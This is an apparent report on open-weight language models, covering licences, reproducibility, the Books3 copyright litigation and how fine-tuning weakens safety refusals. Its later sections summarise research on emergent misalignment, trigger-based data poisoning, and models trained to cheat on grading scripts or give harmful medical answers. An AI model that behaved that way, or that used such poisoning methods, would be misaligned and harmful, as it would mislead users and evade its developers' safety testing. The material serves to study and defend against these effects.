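A developer may have faster hardware than its users, even when both run the same weights. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard service and 2,200 on a new Amazon chip, which is so far available only to a limited group of customers.

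In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common difficulties with open models were infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment complexity (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Companies put open models into production less often than proprietary ones, by 12 percentage points. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' abilities, and the answers largely support that view.

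### What the licences allow

TII changed Falcon's licence terms several times. The first licence (TII, 2023) required companies that made money from the model to pay royalties. TII later put Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, but wrote a new licence for Falcon-180B in September 2023.

The new licence was free of charge and allowed commercial use, but anyone who wanted to offer Falcon-180B to others as a shared service for generating text or fine-tuning needed TII's permission. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies could still build the model into their own products, or rent machines to run a private copy.

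Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* distinguishes restrictions on harmful uses, which some people defend as a way to manage risk, from restrictions on competitors, which it describes as more controversial. Both conflict with the standard definition of open-source software. The hosting rule also affected researchers, because shared services are often the cheapest way to use a model that needs eight processors.

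Under TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), users may not break the law, spread provably false information to hurt people, defame or harass anyone, or harm or exploit "living beings in any way". Read literally, the last rule could stop a laboratory from using Falcon-180B to plan experiments on mice, although TII probably did not intend that.

The terms can change after a researcher has downloaded the model, even if the saved weights stay the same. The licences for several Falcon models (TII, 2024) require users to follow the latest version of the use policy, which TII may update. Developers who distribute a derived model must pass the same restrictions on to its users and credit TII in public statements. In 2024, TII dropped the hosting rule from its licences for Falcon 2 11B and Falcon Mamba 7B but kept the use policy.

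The licences also list training datasets as part of a model's "source" form and classify a trained model as "object" form, the term for software that a machine has already processed. By that definition, TII released Falcon-180B without its source. The Open Source Initiative takes a similar view of weights in the dispute over open source.

Moonshot AI's conditions depend mainly on revenue. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was a standard permissive licence, except that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds another for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

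That total includes all the group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Universities and hospitals that only use the model themselves are unaffected, since the licence exempts internal use.

The exemption does not cover outputs that reach third parties, so a law firm that sends a client a memo written with K3 is not exempt. But the firm still would not need an agreement, because it is not selling access to a model, and the naming rule applies only to very large products.

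| Model | Offering it as a hosted service | Restrictions on use | Credit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B, Falcon-40B | Allowed | None beyond the law | Keep the licence notices |
| Falcon-180B | Needs TII's permission | TII's policy, which can change | In public statements about derived models |
| Falcon 2 11B | Allowed | TII's policy, which can change | In public statements about derived models |
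| Kimi K3 | Needs an agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | None beyond the law | Model's name on very large products |

Other developers also write their own licence terms. Willison notes that the licence for Devstral 2, a 2025 coding model from Mistral, gives no rights to companies above a certain monthly revenue. Moonshot's rule instead depends on what a large company does with the model. A researcher at a large drug company could therefore use K3 internally without asking Moonshot, but would need a separate arrangement with Mistral to use Devstral 2.

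Amazon also released Ergo under a licence of its own, so users need to read the terms before building on it.

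## What can be reproduced from an open release

Researchers like downloadable models partly because others can check their results. How much others can check depends on what they want to repeat, since running a finished model requires much less from its developer than retraining it does.

| Task | Needed from the developer | Computing needed for MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model again | Weights, inference code, prompt format and settings | One large processor |
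| Repeat a fine-tuning | The base model's weights, the fine-tuning data, the training code and settings | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars |
| Train the base model again | The pretraining data, or the code that selects and filters it, with the training code and settings | About $200,000 |

An identical result is realistic only for the first task. Small differences in rounding, data order or starting weights add up over a long training run, so a repeated run almost always produces different weights. Researchers can instead check whether the new model behaves like the old one.

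### Why the same weights can give different text

The program normally draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", two runs produce the same next word 33% of the time (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08²). Researchers can remove this variation by fixing the seed (the number that starts the random draw) or by always taking the most probable token.

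Even then, rounding can change the output, because it makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the values just above 256 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Programs usually add in a finer format, so real differences are much smaller. But the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software and how many requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its text then builds on that token.

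Horace He and colleagues at the American company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in 2025. They sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The team then rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the number of requests, which a customer of a proprietary service can't do. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, although generation was slower.

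Changes to the set-up, such as compressing the weights or changing the prompt, make a bigger difference. One change of prompt moved Falcon-180B's score on a science test by 20 points. Researchers who want others to repeat their results therefore need to save the exact prompts, settings and software versions along with the weights.

### When only the developer has the weights

In August 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba-1.5, two open-weight models that combine attention with state-space layers. Its researchers tested them on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks. They also tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same tasks but could not reproduce its published results, despite what they describe as much effort. In their tests, Gemini often refused or failed to answer. The published results came from a preview version, so the researchers guessed that later updates had made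 Gemini worse at RULER.

AI21's researchers had no way to test that guess. Google might have put a new filter around an unchanged model, or AI21's prompts might have differed from those in the original test. A fixed copy of the preview version would have settled most of the question. If it had matched the published scores in AI21's set-up, the researchers would have known that Google's service had changed. If it had also refused to answer, they could have looked for the fault in their set-up. Anyone who doubts AI21's scores for Jamba can run this kind of check, because the weights are public.

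A company can also withdraw a proprietary model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its code-writing model. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it, and that outsiders would be unable to repeat those experiments. After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for continued access, so anyone checking the published work needed the company's permission.

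Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but outsiders can't run a retired model unless Anthropic makes it available again. Open-weight models also disappear from their developers' pages, as MPT did from MosaicML's, but other people may have copies they are allowed to share.

### What MPT and Falcon left out

The European Open Source AI Index assesses models on 14 points, including weights, data, code and documentation. In the August 2025 entry for MPT, the reviewers describe the training code, LLM Foundry, as well documented, but say that a precise specification of the base model's data is hard to find. They list no research paper.

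That judgement is a little harsh, because MosaicML published a table of the collections it used and their proportions. Still, the table is not enough to rebuild the dataset, because MosaicML filtered and sampled the collections. Someone who followed the table would get different documents in a different order. They could train a similar model, probably with similar scores, but could not say which documents the original was trained on.

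The index is also unreliable for reproducing the fine-tuning of MPT-30B-Instruct. It lists only the examples from Databricks and Anthropic, omitting the long-document tasks that supplied most of the fine-tuning tokens. MosaicML published the full mixture separately as instruct-v3.

The OSAI Index's *Falcon* entry now covers a newer model, Falcon-H1-34B, but its comment on pretraining data quotes TII's description of the 2023 models. The reviewers note that TII released only a small sample of RefinedWeb. With more than half as many tokens as MPT-7B saw in training, the sample is useful for other research, but not for retraining Falcon. The reviewers found no training code for Falcon-H1-34B.

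Even with all the data and code, retraining Falcon-180B would take about 94 times as much computation as training MPT-7B, and would cost nearly $19 million at the price MosaicML charged.

A detailed description can partly make up for missing code. Falcon's developers explained in a paper how they had filtered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to make their RefinedWeb dataset. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens from the same archive, with the code that produced it. Guilherme Penedo led the work on both datasets. In Hugging Face's tests, small models trained on FineWeb did better than ones trained on RefinedWeb. Other researchers could therefore investigate TII's claim that well-filtered web text is enough to train a strong model, even though they could not rebuild RefinedWeb.

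### StoryWriter and the withdrawn books

Copies of StoryWriter's weights are still available, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Repeating its fine-tuning requires Books3. This collection held nearly 200,000 books from the private file-sharing site Bibliotik, according to Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*.

Hugging Face offered Books3 until October 2023, when it was replaced by a notice that it was "no longer accessible due to reported copyright infringement". The date comes from Saveri Law Firm's *Databricks, Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, a chronology by lawyers for the authors who sued. According to rightsholders in a separate case against Meta, a former Meta researcher testified that he had deleted his copy of Books3 because of the litigation.

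The withdrawal also affects the base models. Databricks' *Defendants' Answer to Second Amended Consolidated Complaint* (2026) admits that MosaicML trained MPT-7B, MPT-30B and StoryWriter on RedPajama-Books, a public collection that contains Books3, and fine-tuned StoryWriter on a filtered fiction subset of Books3. Anyone retraining MPT-7B without the books would have to replace about 30 billion tokens.

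The first authors sued on 8 March 2024. Five writers, including Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds, now represent a proposed class of authors whose books MosaicML copied. MosaicML and Databricks rely on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

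StoryWriter is an awkward model to defend on those grounds. In their *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), the Association of American Publishers and two other publishers' groups quote a description of the model as "designed to read and write fictional stories with super long context lengths". The publishers argue that a model for writing fiction has the same purpose as the novels it was trained on. The companies say their models do not reproduce the authors' books, but the publishers consider the companies' test of this unrealistic.

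In April 2026 Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed another claim, over Databricks' DBRX model, to proceed. The claims over MPT had been pending since 2024. The authors suing Databricks do not allege that DBRX's final training data included their books, only that Databricks copied the books during the model's early development. Databricks argued that this was too remote from the finished model, but Breyer held in his *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) that the strength of the connection was a question for evidence.

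What Databricks allegedly did with the books is redacted in public copies of the order. Developers often train small test models on different datasets before choosing the final mixture. If they published only the final data, others could repeat the training run but could not check the experiments behind that choice.

The court has not yet decided whether MosaicML's copying was fair use. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The court moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026 and has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a log of the case, counted only three other AI copyright suits at this stage when the parties filed their motions, not including one already on appeal.

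The authors also want the court to order the destruction or other disposal of infringing works. If the court counted StoryWriter's weights among those works, it could order the companies to delete their copies, but many copies downloaded since 2023 would probably survive.

### Whether disclosure invites lawsuits

The treatment of MPT and DBRX in the same case suggests that disclosure increases a developer's legal risk. MosaicML published MPT's data sources, and the authors used that information in their first complaint. Databricks admits that it has never publicly identified DBRX's training data. In August 2025 Breyer dismissed the authors' first direct claim over DBRX as "far too generalized", according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025). The MPT claims continued. The authors revived the DBRX claim in January 2026, using evidence that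 emerged during the lawsuit.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish nothing, but it is less clear that this lawsuit caused Databricks' silence. DBRX came out only 19 days after the first complaint. By then, other AI companies were already facing copyright suits, and many published little about their data.

The authors reply that they can't enforce their rights against a developer who conceals what it copied. In a joint letter to the court (Saveri, Wakefield and colleagues, *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, 2025), their lawyers complained of "newfound secrecy" and said they had no other way to learn what was in DBRX's training data. The companies' lawyers answered that the authors needed a plausible claim before they could demand documents about DBRX. They also said that the companies had already handed over more than 40 terabytes of material about MPT, and that DBRX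 was not trained on Books3 or RedPajama-Books.

The companies' rule protects defendants from speculative searches through their files, but authors often can't get the evidence they need to bring a claim unless they already have one. These authors avoided this problem because MosaicML's openness about MPT had already given them a case against the same companies.

Another objection comes from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), written in support of the companies by a civil-liberties group and a technology-industry coalition. It warns that the authors' proposed rule, that training on unlawfully acquired copies can't be fair use, would threaten public datasets in general. Collections of web pages inevitably include some infringing material, and the researchers who use them usually had no part in compiling them. The brief cites a finding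 that at least 64% of language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl data. It argues that requiring licenses for everything would leave AI development to the few companies able to pay.

The publishers respond that a market for licensing text to AI developers already exists and is growing. Their argument is stronger for books than for the web, because a developer can usually identify a book's author and publisher, but nobody could trace the owners of billions of web pages.

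If every developer had to disclose its training data, those that do so voluntarily would no longer be at a disadvantage. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, even if they publish the weights. The summary names the main collections but doesn't list individual works. Authors can use it to start looking for their own work, but it has too little detail for researchers to rebuild the data.

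### Experiments that need the data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed its 2023 Pythia models for studying training. It trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints of each.

Knowing the order of the training data allowed EleutherAI to test whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. It counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorised passages were spread almost evenly through the training run, so a developer who wants to stop a model memorising private text can't rely on placing that text early. Nobody could have run this test with the weights alone, because it requires the training data and its order.

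In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained five small sizes of Pythia, up to 410 million parameters, nine more times each with different starting weights and data orders. Most runs developed similarly, but a few were clear outliers. A published model usually comes from a single run, so experiments like this help readers judge whether a finding would hold if the developer trained the model again. Ten runs at MPT-7B's price would cost $2 million, which explains why the researchers used small models.

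Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, helped researchers investigate why random rewards had improved an open-weight model's mathematics score. Rulin Shao and colleagues had trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 29 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 21 points when they gave rewards at random. One suspicion was that Qwen's pretraining data had included the test questions and that almost any further training helped the model recall them. Outsiders could not search the data for the questions because Alibaba had not published it.

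Ai2 had removed test questions from Olmo 3's training data. When it trained the model with random rewards, the scores did not improve. This is consistent with the suspicion about Qwen but does not prove it, since the models differ in other ways.

Mozilla mentions Apertus, a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. It came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers excluded websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages had been in an archive for years. They also left about one token in fifty out of the training loss, which makes it harder for a model to learn long passages word for word. Because they controlled the data, they could insert passages a known number of times and check how much the model memorised.

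Even when developers publish everything, others may not be able to use it later. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which includes Books3, so anyone repeating the work now faces the same missing books as with StoryWriter. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, with eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or under open licences. They used it to train Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. Its size and amount of training were almost the same as MPT-7B's. Comma performed about as well as Meta's first Llama model of that size, which MosaicML had aimed to match. At least by 2023 standards, then, developers could have trained a competitive small model without pirated books.

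### What fully open models give up

Olmo 3 and Apertus both accept about 65,000 tokens, the length MosaicML used to train StoryWriter in 2023. The 150,000-token patient record in the earlier example would not fit in either model, nor would the million-token inputs that Kimi K3 accepts. Olmo 3's largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as K3. The newer Olmicro models are much smaller.

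For research on long context, their published data partly makes up for the shorter windows. Ai2 extended Olmo 3's context by training the smaller version on 50 billion extra tokens and the larger one on 100 billion, with many of the long documents taken from scientific PDFs. Other researchers can change that mixture and repeat the training to test whether an improvement on research papers came from longer training sequences or from seeing more research papers. That question remains open for MPT-7B-8K because MosaicML also changed the subject matter of its training data.

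Ai2 estimates that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The larger Apertus model took about six million processor-hours on newer Nvidia hardware, which would cost $12 million at the same rate. These figures leave out salaries and most of the earlier experiments.

Limited budgets probably explain more of the gap in capability than openness does. Ai2 reports that Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But a company that could afford to train a much larger fully open model would, by releasing it, give competitors the results of its work on data and let copyright owners search the training data for their works.

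## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

Few hospitals or law firms can afford to train a model from scratch, so they are more likely to fine-tune a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

### How a model learns to refuse

A base model, trained only to predict text, does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers people or another model rate as helpful and harmless. After this training, a harmful request makes the tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I can't", far more probable than those that begin an answer.

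Later fine-tuning changes the same weights or, with low-rank adaptation, adds small corrections to them. The penalty is again −log *p*, summed only over the answers in the new dataset. If that dataset contains 8,000 helpful replies and no refusals, training never measures how the model responds to harmful requests, so a change that makes the replies slightly better and refusals much rarer still lowers the penalty. Helpful replies also tend to answer straight away, and the model can learn to do the same with requests it used to refuse.

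### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating.

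| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

A small set of deliberately harmful examples did much more damage, raising the share to at least 80% in both models.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five harmless datasets and only 1,600 examples per run. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

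The type of training data mattered a lot. With low-rank adaptation on the seven main models, compliance rose by that much in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on a set of coding instructions. It never rose that much on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and did so on mathematics problems in only one model, Ai2's OLMo-2-13B. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It began to answer after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on mathematics.

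Fine-tuning all the weights weakened safety more than low-rank adaptation did, leaving two models complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about five points apart, and 26 points apart in one case. An organisation that retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume the earlier safety results still apply.

### What changes inside the model

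A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. To tell which had happened, Cao and colleagues examined the models' activations. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the activations in one layer to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

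They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before fine-tuning in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones. The two groups typically kept 38% of their original separation in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The bank-robbery request moved about halfway to the harmless average after training on Alpaca and hardly moved after training on mathematics.

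This suggests that the models still register harm but act on it less. It doesn't prove that the drift causes the compliance, because the researchers measured the activations without changing them. The probe was also less accurate on requests from other sources. In versions with weakened refusals, it kept 84% of its separation at the end of those requests.

Fine-tuning can make a model give more unsafe answers, and general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared an ordinary fine-tune with two random weight changes of the same size. The fine-tune raised the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect. Another fine-tune, on news summaries, made the model better at summarising but still raised the rate by 4.5 points.

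### Medical and other specialist models

Fine-tuning on exam questions left refusals mostly intact in Cao's tests, but fine-tuning on conversations with patients may not. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. After training, the model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem. The consultations may have weakened refusals more than MedQA did because, like Alpaca, they teach a model to reply freely to whatever someone asks. The two experiments also used different models, which could explain some of the difference.

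Customer-service data can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained several open chat models on 5,000 real messages from a booking service. Clear refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and they fell most when the messages still contained personal information.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested published medical models on 1,100 dangerous questions that sound medically plausible, on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. A GPT-5 model judged the answers.

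| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The medical models made from Llama range from nearly as safe as the general version to far less safe, so specialising a model does not have one predictable effect on safety. Li and colleagues compared finished models instead of training their own. If a developer started from the base model, fine-tuning could not have removed the chat version's refusals, because the medical model never had them.

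A different test gave nearly the opposite result for one of these families. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training consistently made UltraMedical safer than its parent, while Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 became less safe. The two tests may have used different versions of the models, and one used commands to a robot while the other used questions about drugs. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which covers 100 models including widely used medical and legal ones, found that models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

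Fine-tuning can also make models less safe in longer conversations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores models' safety from 1 to 10 on Japanese conversations that begin innocently and lead up to a harmful medical request. Qwen3-32B scored 6.40, and II-Medical-32B, a medical model made from it, scored 4.85. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 5.60 and 4.50. The medical models passed even fewer of the conversations in English, so the use of Japanese probably doesn't explain their lower scores.

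Safe behaviour in a clinic involves more than refusing requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version. In 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, the original gave biased judgments in 6 and the medical version in 13. The medical version also handled contradictory information worse, failing in 12 cases where a stronger model stayed correct, compared with 8 for the original. These samples are small, but contradictions matter in real records, for example when a later note cancels a penicillin allergy.

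### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals may still behave well until someone asks for something harmful. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

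When the flawed code was requested for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intent behind it.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens its tendency to imitate malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activations that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better.

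Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models and searched a million web pages for text that activated them. The search found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. A hospital probably need not worry about a few dark passages in its documents, but example answers that consistently give bad advice are more dangerous.

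The most direct test of this explanation is Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Nadaf ran the same text through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, before any harmful training.

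Nadaf then trained the model on bad data while blocking those activation patterns. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns of the same size made no difference. Adding the patterns to the original model without any training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

That is good evidence that the broad change draws on something already in the model. The blocking experiment is less precise than it looks, though, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf's fine-tunes did not reproduce Betley's comparison. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. All the results come from one model.

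Other researchers emphasise different causes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that misalignment can result from training a model to give answers that conflict with its own beliefs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the persona studies for relying on complicated, subjectively defined changes to a model's activations. It also cites work suggesting that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. These ideas are compatible. For example, training a model to give knowingly false answers could activate a malicious persona.

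### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Poisoned data is training data that teaches a model unwanted behaviour, often only in response to a trigger such as a particular word. Adding clean data normally dilutes the poison, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean data makes it work.

In the simplest experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for just as long on Michael's lists alone had no effect.

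Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the name Michael with a number task. The model can attribute the German influence to either one, and training favours the task, which makes up most of the example. Ordinary questions aren't number tasks, so no German appears. The clean lists show that number tasks alone don't go with German, which leaves the name. A simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over as

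*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean ones gives 0.76. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness to 72% is not independent evidence.

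The effect also occurred with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples in which an assistant cheats on small tasks, under an instruction that only passing the grading script matters. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate rose to 15.7% when cheating examples made up only a fifth of a dataset of the same size and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction. The model trained on this mixture had a rate of 4.5% under the normal instruction, so testing it without the grading-script instruction would have missed the problem.

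Checking datasets one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a hospital buys consultations that all start with the supplier's standard heading, and a few hundred contain subtly bad advice. It trains a trial model on them, finds no problem and adds its own clean consultations, which lack the heading. From the contrast between the two sets, the final model could learn to associate bad advice with the heading. To detect this, the hospital would need to test a model trained on the final mixture, using prompts with and without each source's distinctive features. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing, but have not tested whether this works.

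The risk may be smaller in practice, because the researchers built the poisoned data themselves and tested only two language models, both small. Unrelated clean data also had much less effect, and often none. However, a large enough amount of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to mix examples of refusals into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its rate of the most harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples added to the data, the rate was 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so the safety examples recovered less than half of the loss, and adding more soon stopped helping.

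Good data can also repair emergent misalignment, or at least appear to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless data reversed it, even when the data was unrelated to safety. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites later work in which diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, only hid the misalignment from general tests. It returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who repairs a medical model this way should therefore test it on medical prompts like those in its training data, as well as on general ones.

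*RefusalGuard* (2026) describes another approach, which limits how training can change the model in order to preserve the activation patterns associated with refusing. After ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful requests. The constrained method preserved more refusals on general, medical and mathematical data, but the models learned their new tasks slightly less well. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA weakened refusals more than the constrained method did, so Cao's reassuring result for that dataset may depend on the training settings.

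Developers can also correct the weights after training, but the correction needs as much testing as the fine-tuning did. In the *SafeTune* clinical example, a small correction raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, still well below the original 87.0%, and left medical accuracy almost unchanged at 50.0%. In a separate run, a full-strength correction reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

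Filtering the pretraining data aims to keep some hazardous knowledge out of a model altogether, whereas refusals only control what the model does with its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on the missing material and performed normally on other subjects.

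However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in their input. A model with a million-token context window can accept several textbooks, so filtering offers less protection if a user already has the documents or the model can search for them.

Filtering is also poorly suited to much of medicine, because a clinical assistant needs to know about overdoses and drug interactions, the same subjects on which many of Li's models gave dangerous answers. Only the developer who pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data, so a hospital that downloads Llama or Qwen has to accept the developer's choices.

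### Whether openness is the cause

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and change its other behaviour even when its weights are private. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safety behaviour than Llama-2 in the 2023 tests, although OpenAI kept its weights private and ran the training itself. Betley's team also found that training on old-fashioned bird names made a model answer like someone from the 19th century. This related effect was much stronger in the proprietary GPT-4.1 than in open-weight models.

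Openness affects what a developer can do about fine-tuning's effects on safety. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect customers' data, add its own safety examples and test the resulting model before anyone uses it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites guides in which OpenAI and Microsoft describe safety checks for fine-tuning.

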